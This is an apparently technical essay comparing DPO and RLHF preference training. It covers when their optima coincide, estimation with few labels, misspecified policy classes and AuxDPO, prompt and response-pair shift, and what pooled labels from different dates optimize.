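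With unlimited data, 73.1 percent of DPO's labels for this pair favor A and 26.9 percent favor B. Writing u for the difference in implicit reward, which equals δ_θ + 3 here, the average loss is

−0.731 log σ(u) − 0.269 log σ(−u).

The derivative of the loss with respect to u is σ(u) − 0.731, which is zero only at u = 1. Because the loss is convex, this is its minimum, and δ_θ is again −2. The loss falls from 0.693 before training to 0.582 at this point. Making A as probable as B would raise it to 0.855, above its starting value. For other numbers, the minimum is at δ_θ equal to δ_ref plus the margin divided by β, whether that sum is positive or negative. If the comparisons link all of a prompt's responses to one another, matching these log ratios also determines the whole policy.

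The error is in Yang and colleagues' proof. They show that the condition is sufficient using Bradley-Terry frequencies, which include comparisons in which annotators chose B. But their argument that it is necessary uses only comparisons in which annotators chose A. They raise the log ratio slightly above the RLHF optimum, find that the loss on those comparisons falls, and conclude that the RLHF optimum can't be DPO's. This calculation doesn't use the sign of δ_π*, so it would give the same result for pairs that satisfy the condition. The equivalence therefore fails for every pair when annotators always choose A, but it holds for every pair when they choose A and B at Bradley-Terry frequencies.

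Their appendix partly corrects the main text, which calls the condition essential to the substitution in DPO's derivation. The appendix says that the substitution is valid regardless of the sign and that the condition concerns only the equivalence of the objectives. It also says that DPO's optimum lies at infinity, but this is true only if all the labels for a pair agree.

*FestDPO* (Lee, Sim and colleagues, 2026) supports the standard result with an experiment. It extends DPO to models that generate images and similar outputs in a few steps. In a one-dimensional test, Lee, Sim and colleagues drew pairs of outputs from four such models and labelled each pair with the Bradley-Terry model under a known reward. After training, the KL divergence between each model and the RLHF optimum was only about 0.003.

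Yang and colleagues are right that the optimum can rank the rejected response higher. They acknowledge that RLHF produces the same ranking, which they call the optimal trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. This matters when preferences change, because an outdated policy is a poor reference. In the reversed-preference example, retraining from the old policy led to a 50:50 split, where the log ratio is zero, the boundary of their condition. DPO and RLHF both give this result, so switching between them wouldn't help.

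### Few labels and weak gradients

The criticism is stronger for real datasets, which often contain only one label per pair. If the only label for our example favors A, the loss is −log σ(u), which keeps falling as u increases. If it favors B, which happens 27 percent of the time, the loss keeps falling as the policy moves towards B. DPO has no finite optimum in either case, so the target is not −2.

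More labels bring the target closer. With ten labels, of which seven favor A, the estimated margin is log(7/3), or 0.85, and DPO's optimum is −2.15. But in about 4 percent of ten-label samples, all ten annotators choose A, and the optimum is again at infinity. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes DPO and related methods for treating labels as deterministic even though human judgments vary.

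An explicit reward model has the same problem in principle, since a single label also drives its fitted margin towards infinity. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) finds that both PPO-style RLHF and DPO are prone to overoptimization with limited data, and replaces the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence. In practice, RLHF differs from DPO because it fits the rewards and trains the policy in separate stages. If the developer keeps the fitted rewards finite, for example by ending the first stage early, the KL penalty in the second stage still limits how far the policy moves. Ending DPO training early limits both the fitted rewards and the policy's movement at once.

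Having only one label per pair also hides changes in preferences. If an annotator judged a pair once, in 2023, the loss contains no evidence that anyone would now choose differently, and it treats that choice as unanimous. A neural network doesn't set each pair's probabilities independently, so labels on similar pairs can moderate the effect. How much they do depends on whether the network treats the pairs as similar and whether the other labels are more recent.

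Yang and colleagues' other objection is that DPO's gradients weaken before the policy ranks the preferred response higher. The size of the gradient with respect to the log ratio is β σ(−u). At the start of training u is zero, so it is β/2 however badly the reference policy ranks the pair. It then falls as the policy improves on the reference. With β = 0.1, by the time the two responses are equally probable, it has fallen by 15 percent if the reference log ratio is −3, and by 98 percent if the reference log ratio is −47, which is roughly one standard deviation in Yang and colleagues' data.

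Kruzhilov shows that weak gradients can stop training well before the optimum. He assumes that training effectively ends when the gradient drops below a tolerance τ. For a pair whose labels all agree, the change in log ratio is then

(1/β) log(β/τ − 1),

provided that β is greater than 2τ. Below that value the policy barely moves, and the largest change occurs at about β = 4.6τ. In his experiments on a language model with four billion parameters, using plain gradient descent, the final KL divergence per token was 0.83 at β = 0.002 but only 0.54 at β = 0.01. At still smaller values the policy stayed close to the reference, although the theory predicts that a smaller penalty permits a larger departure. Optimizers that adapt their step size partly mask the effect. Kruzhilov doesn't claim that DPO has a different optimum, only that training may not reach it.

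Yang and colleagues measured how often their condition fails on a common preference dataset, using Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy. At β = 0.1, 45.5 percent of pairs violated it. The reward margin divided by β averaged only 0.20, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the reference policy gives the preferred response a lower probability. A lower probability is a weak sign of misalignment for long texts. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so longer answers usually have lower probabilities whatever their quality. The scale of the rewards is also doubtful, because under the Bradley-Terry model an average margin of 0.02 would mean that people choose the preferred answer about 50.5 percent of the time.

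In a further experiment, they trained the reference model on rejected responses from 20, 30 or 40 percent of the data, then used the remaining pairs for preference training. They compared DPO with their own method, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), which adds a term that rewards a higher log ratio for each preferred response. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers, length-corrected win rates were 15 to 17 percent for DPO and 24 to 28 percent for CPO. This is good evidence that CPO works better with a poor reference model, but the experiment included no policy trained with RLHF, so it can't show that DPO departs from RLHF.

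A reference model trained on responses that the labels reject resembles a model trained before preferences changed, so CPO might help a developer who has new labels but only an old model to start from. If the labels are outdated instead, CPO would make matters worse, because it pushes the policy harder towards the recorded choice. Yang and colleagues mention the related risk that stronger adherence to preference data may amplify its biases.

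## When the fixed prompt distribution matters

The idealized policy in the RLHF and DPO derivations does not need a fixed prompt distribution in the way it needs a fixed reward. This is true even though RLHF maximizes an average over prompts and the DPO loss averages over comparisons, each of which belongs to a prompt.

### Each prompt has its own optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derive the RLHF optimum for a "general non-parametric policy class", in which the response probabilities for one prompt place no limits on those for another. If prompt x has frequency ρ(x), the identity we derived for a single prompt turns the whole objective into

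Σ_x ρ(x) [β log Z(x) − β KL(π(·|x)‖π*(·|x))].

Each bracket involves only one prompt, and the policy can bring every divergence to zero at once, so π* is the same for any positive prompt frequencies. If programming questions become more common, the average score may change, but the optimal probabilities of the answers to each question stay the same. The same holds for DPO with unlimited Bradley-Terry labels, because the policy can match the label probabilities on each prompt separately.

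A prompt with frequency zero is an exception, because it drops out of the sum and any answer to it is equally good. Most of what users type falls under this exception, since few of their prompts appear word for word in the training data. Developers rely on the model's shared parameters to apply what it learned on one prompt to others, and those shared parameters also make the frequencies matter.

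When labels are limited, prompt frequencies also matter for an unrestricted policy. Suppose one prompt has 800 labels and another has 200, and both have a true margin of 1. The standard error of the estimated margin is about 0.08 for the first prompt and 0.16 for the second. DPO divides the estimated margin by β, so with β = 0.1 the standard errors in the policy's log-odds are about 0.8 and 1.6. Swapping the label counts would swap these errors but leave the target for each prompt unchanged.

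### Two prompts and one parameter

Suppose a child and a physics student both ask why the sky is blue. Response A is short and response B is detailed. The margin of A over B is +1 for the child and −1 for the student, and the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5. An unrestricted policy would set the log-odds of A to 1/β for the child and −1/β for the student. But suppose the model has only one parameter, θ, which sets the log-odds of A for both prompts. We calculated the numbers below for this invented case.

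If the child's question makes up 80 percent of prompts, the average margin is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The KL divergence is the same on both prompts, so the prompt distribution affects RLHF's optimum only through this average, and the optimum is θ = 0.6/β.

DPO averages people's choices instead of their margins. With unlimited labels, A wins in 0.8σ(1) + 0.2σ(−1) = 63.9 percent of comparisons. The implicit margin is βθ on both prompts, so the loss is lowest where σ(βθ) = 0.639, which gives θ = 0.569/β.

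If the shares are swapped so that the student's question makes up 80 percent of prompts, RLHF gives θ = −0.6/β and DPO gives θ = −0.569/β. Both models switch from favoring short answers to favoring detailed ones, although neither the child's nor the student's preferences have changed.

After such a swap, keeping the old RLHF policy can be worse than using the reference policy. With β = 1 and rewards of 1 for the better response and 0 for the other, the RLHF policy scores 0.544 on the original prompt mix but 0.370 on the new one. On either mix, the reference policy scores 0.5 and the unrestricted optimum scores 0.620.

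RLHF and DPO nearly agree here, but they can disagree about the direction of change when some margins are much larger than others. If the shares return to their original values but the student cares more, with rewards of 0 for A and 5 for B, the average margin is −0.2 and RLHF leans slightly towards detailed answers. The student's stronger preference affects DPO's labels only by making the student choose B more reliably. A still wins 58.6 percent of comparisons, so DPO leans towards short answers, with θ = 0.348/β. At β = 1, this lowers the expected reward from 0.90 under the reference policy to 0.88, even though the labels are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

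These RLHF results assume a reward model that can fit a different margin for each prompt. If the reward model also had to use one margin for both, it would fit the same margin as DPO, and the two methods would produce the same policy.

The example is an extreme case, because a model with billions of parameters can easily learn to answer children and physics students differently if the prompt reveals who is asking. Such conflicts are more likely when prompts look alike or when the developer trains only a small part of the network.

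### DPO as a weighted projection

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe what DPO does when the policy class is too limited to represent the RLHF optimum. Write p for the share of people who prefer one response in a pair, and q for the share that the policy's implicit reward predicts. With unlimited labels, the average loss on the pair is the entropy of p plus KL(p‖q). The entropy doesn't depend on the policy, so DPO minimizes

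Σ n(x,y,y′) · KL(p‖q),

where the sum runs over all pairs and n is the number of times annotators compared the pair.

DPO picks the implicit reward closest to the true reward among those the policy class can express, with distance weighted by the comparison counts. Gopalan and colleagues call this a projection. If the class can express the true reward (up to a constant per prompt), every KL term can be zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO fits frequent comparisons at the expense of rare ones. In the two-prompt example, the true margins are 1 and −1, but the policy class can express only equal margins on both prompts, and DPO gives 0.569 for both.

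Their main example has one prompt and three responses, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so the second response is best. The policy gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes all three equally likely. The one parameter ties the implicit margins together:

| Comparison | True margin | Margin the policy can express |
|---|---|---|
| First over third | 1 | βθ |
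| First over second | −1 | 2βθ |
| Second over third | 2 | −βθ |

Fitting the first row requires a positive θ, and fitting the other two requires a negative one. When the dataset compares the first and third responses 50 times and each of the other pairs 5 times, the first row outweighs the other two. Gopalan and colleagues report θ = 0.40, which we reproduce with β = 1. The probability of the first response rises from 0.33 to 0.47, and that of the best response falls from 0.33 to 0.21. The expected reward drops from 2 to about 1.90, so the trained policy is worse than the reference even before subtracting the KL penalty.

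With 10 comparisons of each pair, DPO gives θ = −0.43. The probability of the best response rises to 0.48, and the expected reward rises to 2.17. People's preferences are identical in the two datasets.

Equal counts don't always help, because the result also depends on the reference policy. If the reference has θ = 2, it already gives the first response 87 percent of the time. DPO on equal counts reduces this to 80 percent, but most of that lost probability moves to the third response, the worst one. The expected reward falls from 1.90 to 1.87. In a talk on this work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), Gopalan warns that such failures are hard to anticipate because they depend on the preference data.

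### When RLHF does better

Gopalan and colleagues contrast this with two-stage RLHF, which can't lower the expected reward below the reference policy's if the policy class contains that policy. RLHF chooses the policy with the highest expected reward minus KL penalty. The reference policy has no penalty, and the penalty is never negative, so the chosen policy's expected reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's.

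The argument requires an accurate reward model and training that finds the best policy in the class. The guarantee also covers only the average over the training prompts. In our two-prompt example, RLHF raises that average but makes answers to the student worse. When the student's question becomes the common one, the new average falls below the reference policy's.

For a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference, Gopalan and colleagues derive an approximate RLHF solution:

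θ* ≈ θ_ref + (1/β) F⁻¹g.

Here g is the gradient of the expected reward at the reference policy, and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the response probabilities react to each parameter. Both are averages over prompts, so the solution depends on how often each prompt occurs but not on which responses annotators compared. In the two-prompt example, g is 0.15 and F is 0.25, which again gives 0.6/β.

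How much of this advantage RLHF keeps depends on the reward model. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song et al., 2025) compares the two methods under unlimited data and exact optimization. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the optimum, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF. If the reward model can express exactly the implicit rewards that the policy can, the two methods perform equally. If both are too limited in different ways, either method can do better.

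Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the policy's layers and gave RLHF the true reward, RLHF beat an online version of DPO, which collects comparisons of the current policy's own responses. When they trained the whole policy but only the last part of the reward model, DPO beat RLHF. GPT-2 Large is very small by current standards, and they ran each experiment only three times, but the results show the effect in a neural network.

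With limited data, the estimation error also depends on the number of parameters. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study policies whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features, up to normalization. Suppose the reward has d_R parameters, the policy has d_P, and there are n labels. If the reward and policy classes are both rich enough, the error is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO, ignoring logarithmic factors. Their analysis also includes a measure of coverage, which worsens when the dataset rarely compares responses that differ in some feature. A change in the prompts can therefore make the estimates less reliable even if no preferences change.

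Nika and colleagues also argue that when the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has a constant extra error, while a developer can control DPO's extra error by adjusting β. DPO's extra error is at most on the order of β times the KL divergence between the best available policy and π*. In our two-prompt example, with the original margins and shares, a small β doesn't remove this error. As β shrinks, the shared-parameter policy almost always gives the student the short answer, while π* almost never does. The product of β and the divergence approaches 0.2, which is the reward the model loses by giving the wrong answer to a fifth of the prompts.

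### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair called AuxDPO. It adds a free number δ(x,y) to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset and trains these numbers together with the policy. The numbers help fit the labels during training but are not part of the final model. To keep them from accounting for all the labels by themselves, AuxDPO allows only combinations that could be added to the reward without changing the approximate RLHF solution.

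In the three-response example with a uniform reference, this restriction gives the first two responses the same δ. The auxiliary numbers can then account for the third response, which the single parameter can't fit along with the other two. The policy alone must fit the margin between the first two responses, which requires 2βθ = −1, so AuxDPO gives θ = −0.5/β whatever the counts. Gopalan and colleagues obtained −0.50 with both sets of counts, and an expected reward of about 2.20.

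AuxDPO's solution matches RLHF's only when β is large. At β = 1, we find that the exact RLHF optimum in this policy class is about θ = −1.0. AuxDPO moves θ from the reference in the right direction, but only about half as far.

Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one setting, they trained the models on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, and evaluated them on two other benchmarks. In the other, they trained and evaluated on separate parts of the same benchmark. AuxDPO improved results more than DPO did in all twelve combinations of model, benchmark and setting. The clearest result is for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. After training on UltraFeedback, the model answered 39.3 percent of questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1 percent with DPO, up from 25.4 percent before training. AuxDPO reserved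 about three times as much memory as DPO on most of the graphics processors.

These large gains are stronger evidence for the method than for the theory. The experiments include no policy trained with two-stage RLHF, so they can't show that AuxDPO gets closer to one. The theory also assumes that there are more combinations of prompt and response than model parameters. A large model has far more parameters than its training set has responses, so usually the only way to satisfy the restriction exactly is to set every δ to zero. For large models, the implementation replaces the restriction with a penalty and keeps the δ values from shrinking to zero.

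AuxDPO also doesn't protect against prompt shift, because its restriction on δ depends on the prompt frequencies. In our two-prompt example, it would give 0.6/β with the original shares and −0.6/β after the swap, as RLHF does.

### New prompts or new pairs of responses

The prompts can stay the same while the responses annotators compare change. This happens whenever a developer collects labels on a new model's answers or changes how it selects pairs. AMALIA's developers, for instance, chose some pairs by reward-model score, which produces very different pairs than drawing two responses at random would.

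With unlimited labels, the effects on the optimal policy are:

| What changes | Unrestricted policy, either method | Shared parameters, RLHF with an accurate reward | Shared parameters, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies of prompts | No effect if every prompt still occurs | Can change the policy | Can change the policy |
| Which responses annotators compare | No effect if comparisons still link all responses | No effect | Can change the policy |

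A prompt shift and a change in preferences also call for different responses. After a prompt shift, an RLHF developer can rerun the reinforcement learning stage on a current sample of prompts without new labels, as long as the reward model is accurate on them. A DPO developer can give more weight to old comparisons on prompts that have become common, but only if the old data includes such prompts. Both approaches require knowing the new mix of prompts, whereas distributionally robust DPO is designed for a range of possible mixes.

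Updating the prompts won't help DPO if the response pairs have changed. A developer who retrains every few months on comparisons of the latest model's answers may see the policy change direction and conclude that preferences have drifted. To check, the developer could take the same pair at two dates and compare the share of annotators who chose each response. If the annotator population and instructions stayed the same, preference drift would change that share, whereas a new mix of prompts or pairs would change only the number of labels the pair receives. This check isn't possible with datasets that have only one label per pair.

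## What pooled comparisons from different times optimize

Preference datasets that combine comparisons from different times usually leave out the date of each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such a missing variable "hidden context" because it influences people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. They focus mainly on differences between annotators, though they also mention preferences that depend on the date. Their theorems allow any hidden variable, including the date.

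### Two responses

For one prompt and two responses, let m_t be the margin of the first response over the second at date t, and w_t the share of the pair's labels that come from that date. If people follow the Bradley-Terry model at each date, the share of all labels that favor the first response approaches

P̄ = Σ_t w_t σ(m_t).

A reward model trained on the pooled labels has only one margin for the pair. It fits best when the logistic function of that margin equals P̄, so the fitted margin is the log-odds of the pooled share:

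m̂ = log(P̄/(1 − P̄)).

RLHF and DPO average the choice probabilities across dates, rather than the margins, and convert that average into a single margin, m̂. Both methods add m̂/β to the reference policy's log-odds. They give the latest labels no extra weight.

As our own example, suppose 70 percent of the labels come from a time when the first response's margin over the second is +1, and 30 percent from a later time when it is −3. The first response wins 73.1 percent of the early comparisons and 4.7 percent of the later ones. Its pooled share is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526, which gives a fitted margin of +0.10. The fitted margin therefore favors the first response, although the average margin (−0.2) and the current margin (−3) both favor the second.

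If the reference policy gives each response a probability of 0.5, the optimal policies give the first response these probabilities:

| Basis for the policy | Margin | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled labels, with RLHF or DPO | +0.10 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Average margin | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Old labels, then new ones with the resulting model as reference | −2 | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Current margin | −3 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |

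At β = 0.1, the pooled policy gives the first response 74 percent of the time, although 95 percent of people now prefer the second. If the current rewards are 0 for the first response and 3 for the second, this policy scores 0.77 on the KL-penalized objective. The reference policy scores 1.5, and the best policy scores 2.93.

Pooling the comparisons and retraining from the old model can rank the same two responses differently. Retraining adds the margins from the two rounds, regardless of how many labels each round had, while pooling averages the rounds' choice probabilities, weighted by their number of labels.

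The fitted margin differs from the average margin because the logistic function flattens out at large margins. A margin of −3 is three times as large as a margin of +1, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from one half. In our example, the average margin turns negative once later labels exceed 25 percent of the dataset, but the fitted margin does so only above 34 percent. With six equal weekly batches and a change in preferences after week four, 50.3 percent of the labels would still favor the first response.

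Gradual drift has a similar effect. If the margin falls steadily from +2 to −1 while labels arrive at a constant rate, the pooled share is 0.605 and the fitted margin is +0.42. This is close to the average margin of +0.5, but people preferred the second response throughout the last third of the period.

Ordinary validation on a random held-out sample of the pooled labels would not reveal the problem, because the model predicts that 52.6 percent of them will favor the first response, and 52.6 percent do. The developer would have to test on the newest labels alone, where the first response wins only 4.7 percent of the time.

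When two dates supply equal numbers of comparisons and have opposite preference margins, m and −m, the pooled share preferring either response is exactly 0.5, because σ(m) + σ(−m) = 1. The fitted margin is then zero, so training returns the reference policy for any β. The pooled labels look the same as if people had been indifferent all along, even if almost everyone had a strong preference at each date.

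With two responses, the margin fitted to the pooled comparisons always lies between the smallest and largest margins at the different times. If people preferred the same response throughout, the fitted margin has the correct sign and only its size can be wrong.

### Three or more responses

Under the Bradley-Terry model, margins add up. If A is 1 better than B, and B is 2 better than C, then A must be 3 better than C. Pooled log-odds generally don't add up, even if people follow the model exactly at each date. To show this, we add a third response to the 70/30 example:

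| Response | Early reward (70% of labels) | Later reward (30%) | Pooled share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 63.7% |
| B | 0 | 3 | 67.7% |
| C | −2 | 1 | 18.6% |

The pooled log-odds are 0.10 for A over B and 2.00 for B over C. For a single reward to fit both, the log-odds for A over C would have to be 2.10, but they are 1.09. This mismatch would remain even with unlimited labels. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves the same point for groups of users, that one Bradley-Terry model can't always represent a mixture of several.

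Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response is preferred to the others. The name comes from a voting rule that scores candidates the same way. They assume unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give every response any value.

The reason is visible in the condition for the lowest loss. At the optimum, the model must reproduce each response's total win rate:

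Σ_c σ(r̂(a) − r̂(c)) = Σ_c P̄(a preferred to c), for every response a,

where the sums run over the other responses. The left side is larger for a response with a higher fitted reward, so the response with the larger total on the right must have the higher reward. The model gets these totals right, but not necessarily the individual pairs.

In our example, B has the highest Borda count. Solving the equations gives a fitted margin of −0.13 for A over B, compared with +0.10 when A and B were the only responses. Adding comparisons with C, a poor response at both dates, reversed the order of A and B even though no label comparing A with B changed.

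In one example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a hidden variable is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and we can read it as the progress of data collection. Response a is worth 10 for the first 60 percent of the period and 0 afterwards. Response b is worth 3 for the first 90 percent and 1 afterwards. Response c is always worth 2. People always choose the response that is worth more at the time.

Responses a, b and c have average values of 6, 2.8 and 2, so a is best on average. But b wins 65 percent of its comparisons and a wins 60 percent, so the fitted reward ranks b first. At the end of the period c is best, although it has the lowest Borda count, 25 percent.

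Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the fitted reward ranks responses by their average utility if the hidden variable adds independent, identically distributed random deviations to the responses' utilities, except for some unusual distributions of those deviations. This condition is plausible for careless mistakes but less so for drift. For example, a safety warning about a painkiller lowers the reward of answers that recommend it and leaves most others unchanged.

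The researchers tested the effect of a hidden variable on reward models based on Llama-2-7B, using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Annotators had judged part of the data by helpfulness and part by harmlessness. At first, the reward models learned to infer the criterion from the prompts, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion.

They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful response above a safe one on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The rate was 52.4 percent after training on helpfulness labels, 3.7 percent after training on harmlessness labels, and 25.1 percent after training on both. A developer who changed the annotators' instructions halfway through a project and pooled the labels could expect a similar compromise between the two sets of instructions.

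The first version of that experiment also suggests an exception for comparisons collected at different times. If later prompts mention new products or events, a large reward model could partly infer the date and learn different preferences for different periods. The labels would then be only partly pooled. Prompts that look the same every year, such as the question about the blue sky, don't contain clues about the date.

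### Which responses annotators compare

Shirali and colleagues extend the Borda result to DPO. If a dataset draws both responses of each pair independently from the same distribution, DPO's implicit reward ranks a response by its probability of beating another response from that distribution. So the policy depends on which alternatives annotators saw, even with unlimited labels. With a single stable reward, the ranking would not depend on those alternatives.

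In one of their examples, two equally large groups of users give three responses the following rewards:

| Response | First group | Second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| y₂ | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| y₃ | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If y₃ makes up 2 percent of the sampled responses and y₁ and y₂ are equally common, DPO's implicit reward ranks y₂ first. If y₃ makes up 4 percent, it ranks y₁ first. The same holds if the two groups are instead two periods with the same number of labels. People now strongly prefer y₂, but whether DPO's implicit reward ranks it first depends on how often y₃ is sampled, even though y₃ was not the favorite in either period.

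The example is delicately balanced, so Shirali and colleagues also looked for real cases in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for the answer options from the replies of different political groups. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appears in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. In half of the affected questions, shifting less than 23 percent of the probability between options was enough. The ranking never changed for the other 80 percent of questions. The study used fixed survey options and estimated rewards, so the proportions may differ for a model's answers.

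Pooling can also favor a compromise. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium length. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward but the highest Borda count. We calculate that a medium summary wins 50.3 percent of its comparisons. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would give it a probability of about 36 percent, up from a third under the reference policy. The policy that is optimal for the average reward would give it less than 2 percent.

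In a simulation with 40 possible responses and three groups, DPO favored the middle group's ideal, while the optimum for the average reward favored the ideals of the two outer groups. If the groups were successive periods in which taste moved steadily in one direction, DPO would favor the taste of the middle period.

An experiment by Shirali and colleagues suggests that the overall damage from pooling can be moderate. They simulated three types of user with different preferences about length and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on the pooled labels. An ordinary reward model matched the average reward on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and DPO matched it on 67.4 percent. A loss designed to recover the average reward raised the reward model to 93.9 percent and DPO to 71.7 percent, so something other than pooling causes most of the gap between them.

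### What undated labels can't reveal

Different histories can produce the same pooled labels. Suppose half the comparisons between two responses were collected early and half late, and the first response won two thirds of them overall. The margin may have been 0.69 at both dates, or 3.37 early and −0.55 late, with win rates of 96.7 and 36.7 percent. In the second case most people now prefer the other response, but the undated labels are the same. We adapted this example from one of Shirali and colleagues' proofs.

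They prove that anonymous labels can't determine even the ranking of responses by average reward. In one version of the argument, they add a large group of indifferent people to any population and scale up the original group's rewards to compensate for its smaller share. The average reward stays the same, but the labels get closer to coin tosses as the added group grows. Since this is possible for every ranking, no algorithm can tell from the labels which ranking is correct.

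Siththaranjan and colleagues have a simpler proof for people who always choose the response they value more. Response a is always worth 0. In one case, b is worth 3 half of the time and −1 otherwise. In another, it is worth 1 half of the time and −3 otherwise. b has the higher average value in the first case and a does in the second, but the labels split evenly in both. If b's lower value came later, dates on the labels would show that people now prefer a. They still wouldn't reveal the average, because choices without randomness contain no information about the strength of a preference.

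Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of labels from the same person are enough to estimate how much margins differ between people, even if nobody is named. Standard estimators can't do this when labels aren't linked by person.

For dates, the equivalent is knowing that two labels come from the same batch. In the two-thirds example, two annotators from the same batch would both choose the first response 44 percent of the time if the margin never changed, and 53 percent of the time if it had reversed. The developer could therefore use batch numbers to detect that preferences differed between batches, but would also need the order of the batches to know which one reflects current preferences.

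Shirali and colleagues use the estimated variance V to correct DPO's predicted probabilities:

P̄ ≈ σ(m̄) + ½ σ″(m̄) V,

where m̄ is the average margin and σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. For our steady drift from +2 to −1, the approximation gives 0.601, close to the exact 0.605. In the 70/30 example it gives 0.492 instead of 0.526, which is on the wrong side of one half, because the margins are too far apart.

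Developers can also find signs of a hidden variable in the labels on many different pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, fits a range of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. In the HH-RLHF experiment, with one version of the method, the responses themselves accounted for 89 percent of the variation in reward after training on helpfulness labels, 77 percent after training on harmlessness labels, and 53 percent after training on both. A developer could look for a similar drop after adding old labels, although it would not show whether time, annotators or instructions had caused it.

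*Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that searches for a set of reward functions or policies, which should include a suitable one for each hidden group. The method might find one policy for early preferences and another for later ones if applied to undated labels. The developer would still need dates or new labels to know which policy to use.

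### How far the result can fall short of the average

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study how much average utility RLHF can lose when people have different preferences. They define distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a person prefers one response to another with probability σ(s × difference in utility), where s measures how consistently people choose. The paper uses β for s, but this β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

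In this setting, DPO and RLHF are equivalent and have the same distortion. This holds even though no single Bradley-Terry model can fit the pooled labels, because both methods minimize the same loss and so arrive at the same imperfect fit. The result requires an unrestricted policy class.

The bounds depend on the factor

k = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)).

When there are many possible responses and each person gives one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below k. The proof uses a small minority that values one response highly and a majority that slightly prefers all the others. The groups are balanced so that every pair of responses splits evenly, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the response with the highest average value. Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is greater than k and at most k².

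If people choose a worthless response over a perfect one 1 percent of the time, s is about 4.6 and k is about 2.34. RLHF without a KL limit then guarantees at least 18 percent of the best average utility, and no method can guarantee more than 43 percent.

With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially in s. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses in which annotators see c far more often than a or b, but the reference policy almost never gives c. The KL limit allows the policy to shift freely between a and b but prevents it from moving to c. The fitted rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c, so a tiny minority can give b the higher reward by raising its win rate against c above a's, even though a has a much higher average utility.

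Pooled data from successive models could resemble this case, because many old labels may involve answers that the current reference policy rarely generates. But the case is a worst case, and Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how often similar cases occur in practice.

They show that another method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee, k, with or without a KL limit. Its goal is a policy that wins at least half of the pooled comparisons against any other policy within the limit. In our 70/30 example without a KL limit, it would always give the first response, which wins 52.6 percent of the pooled labels. It combines people's preferences better, but it doesn't correct for outdated labels.

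### What changes when the hidden variable is time

These theorems are about differences between people, and both Shirali and colleagues and Gölz and colleagues judge policies by the average across users. The formulas for pooled labels also hold for labels pooled across dates, but preference training usually aims to serve people's current preferences. None of the distortion bounds limit how much a policy can lose by that standard.

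For example, suppose preferences change after the first 60 percent of the labels are collected. The first of two responses has a utility of 1 and the second has a utility of 0 until the change, when the utilities swap. Without a KL limit, a model trained with RLHF always gives the first response. This maximizes average utility over the labels, so there is no loss by Gölz and colleagues' measure. But current users get a utility of 0, while the second response would give them 1.

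The weights on different dates also differ in meaning from the weights on different groups of users. If annotators are a random sample of users, each group's share of the labels reflects its share of the population, whereas a date's share reflects how many labels the developer bought at the time. Doubling the budget for one batch would double its influence on the fitted reward, even if the preferences it recorded lasted only a week.

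Shirali and colleagues argue that a suitable target must be a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, because comparisons reveal each group's reward only up to a constant. They weight each person equally, as the natural option. The same argument applies to rewards at different dates, where all the weight could go to the latest date.

The Borda results also require that pairs be uniformly random or that the two responses in each pair be drawn independently from one distribution. In data from successive models, annotators mostly compare old answers with old answers and new ones with new ones, so the two responses in a pooled pair are not independent, even if each batch draws them independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion has no upper limit when the responses in a pair are correlated.

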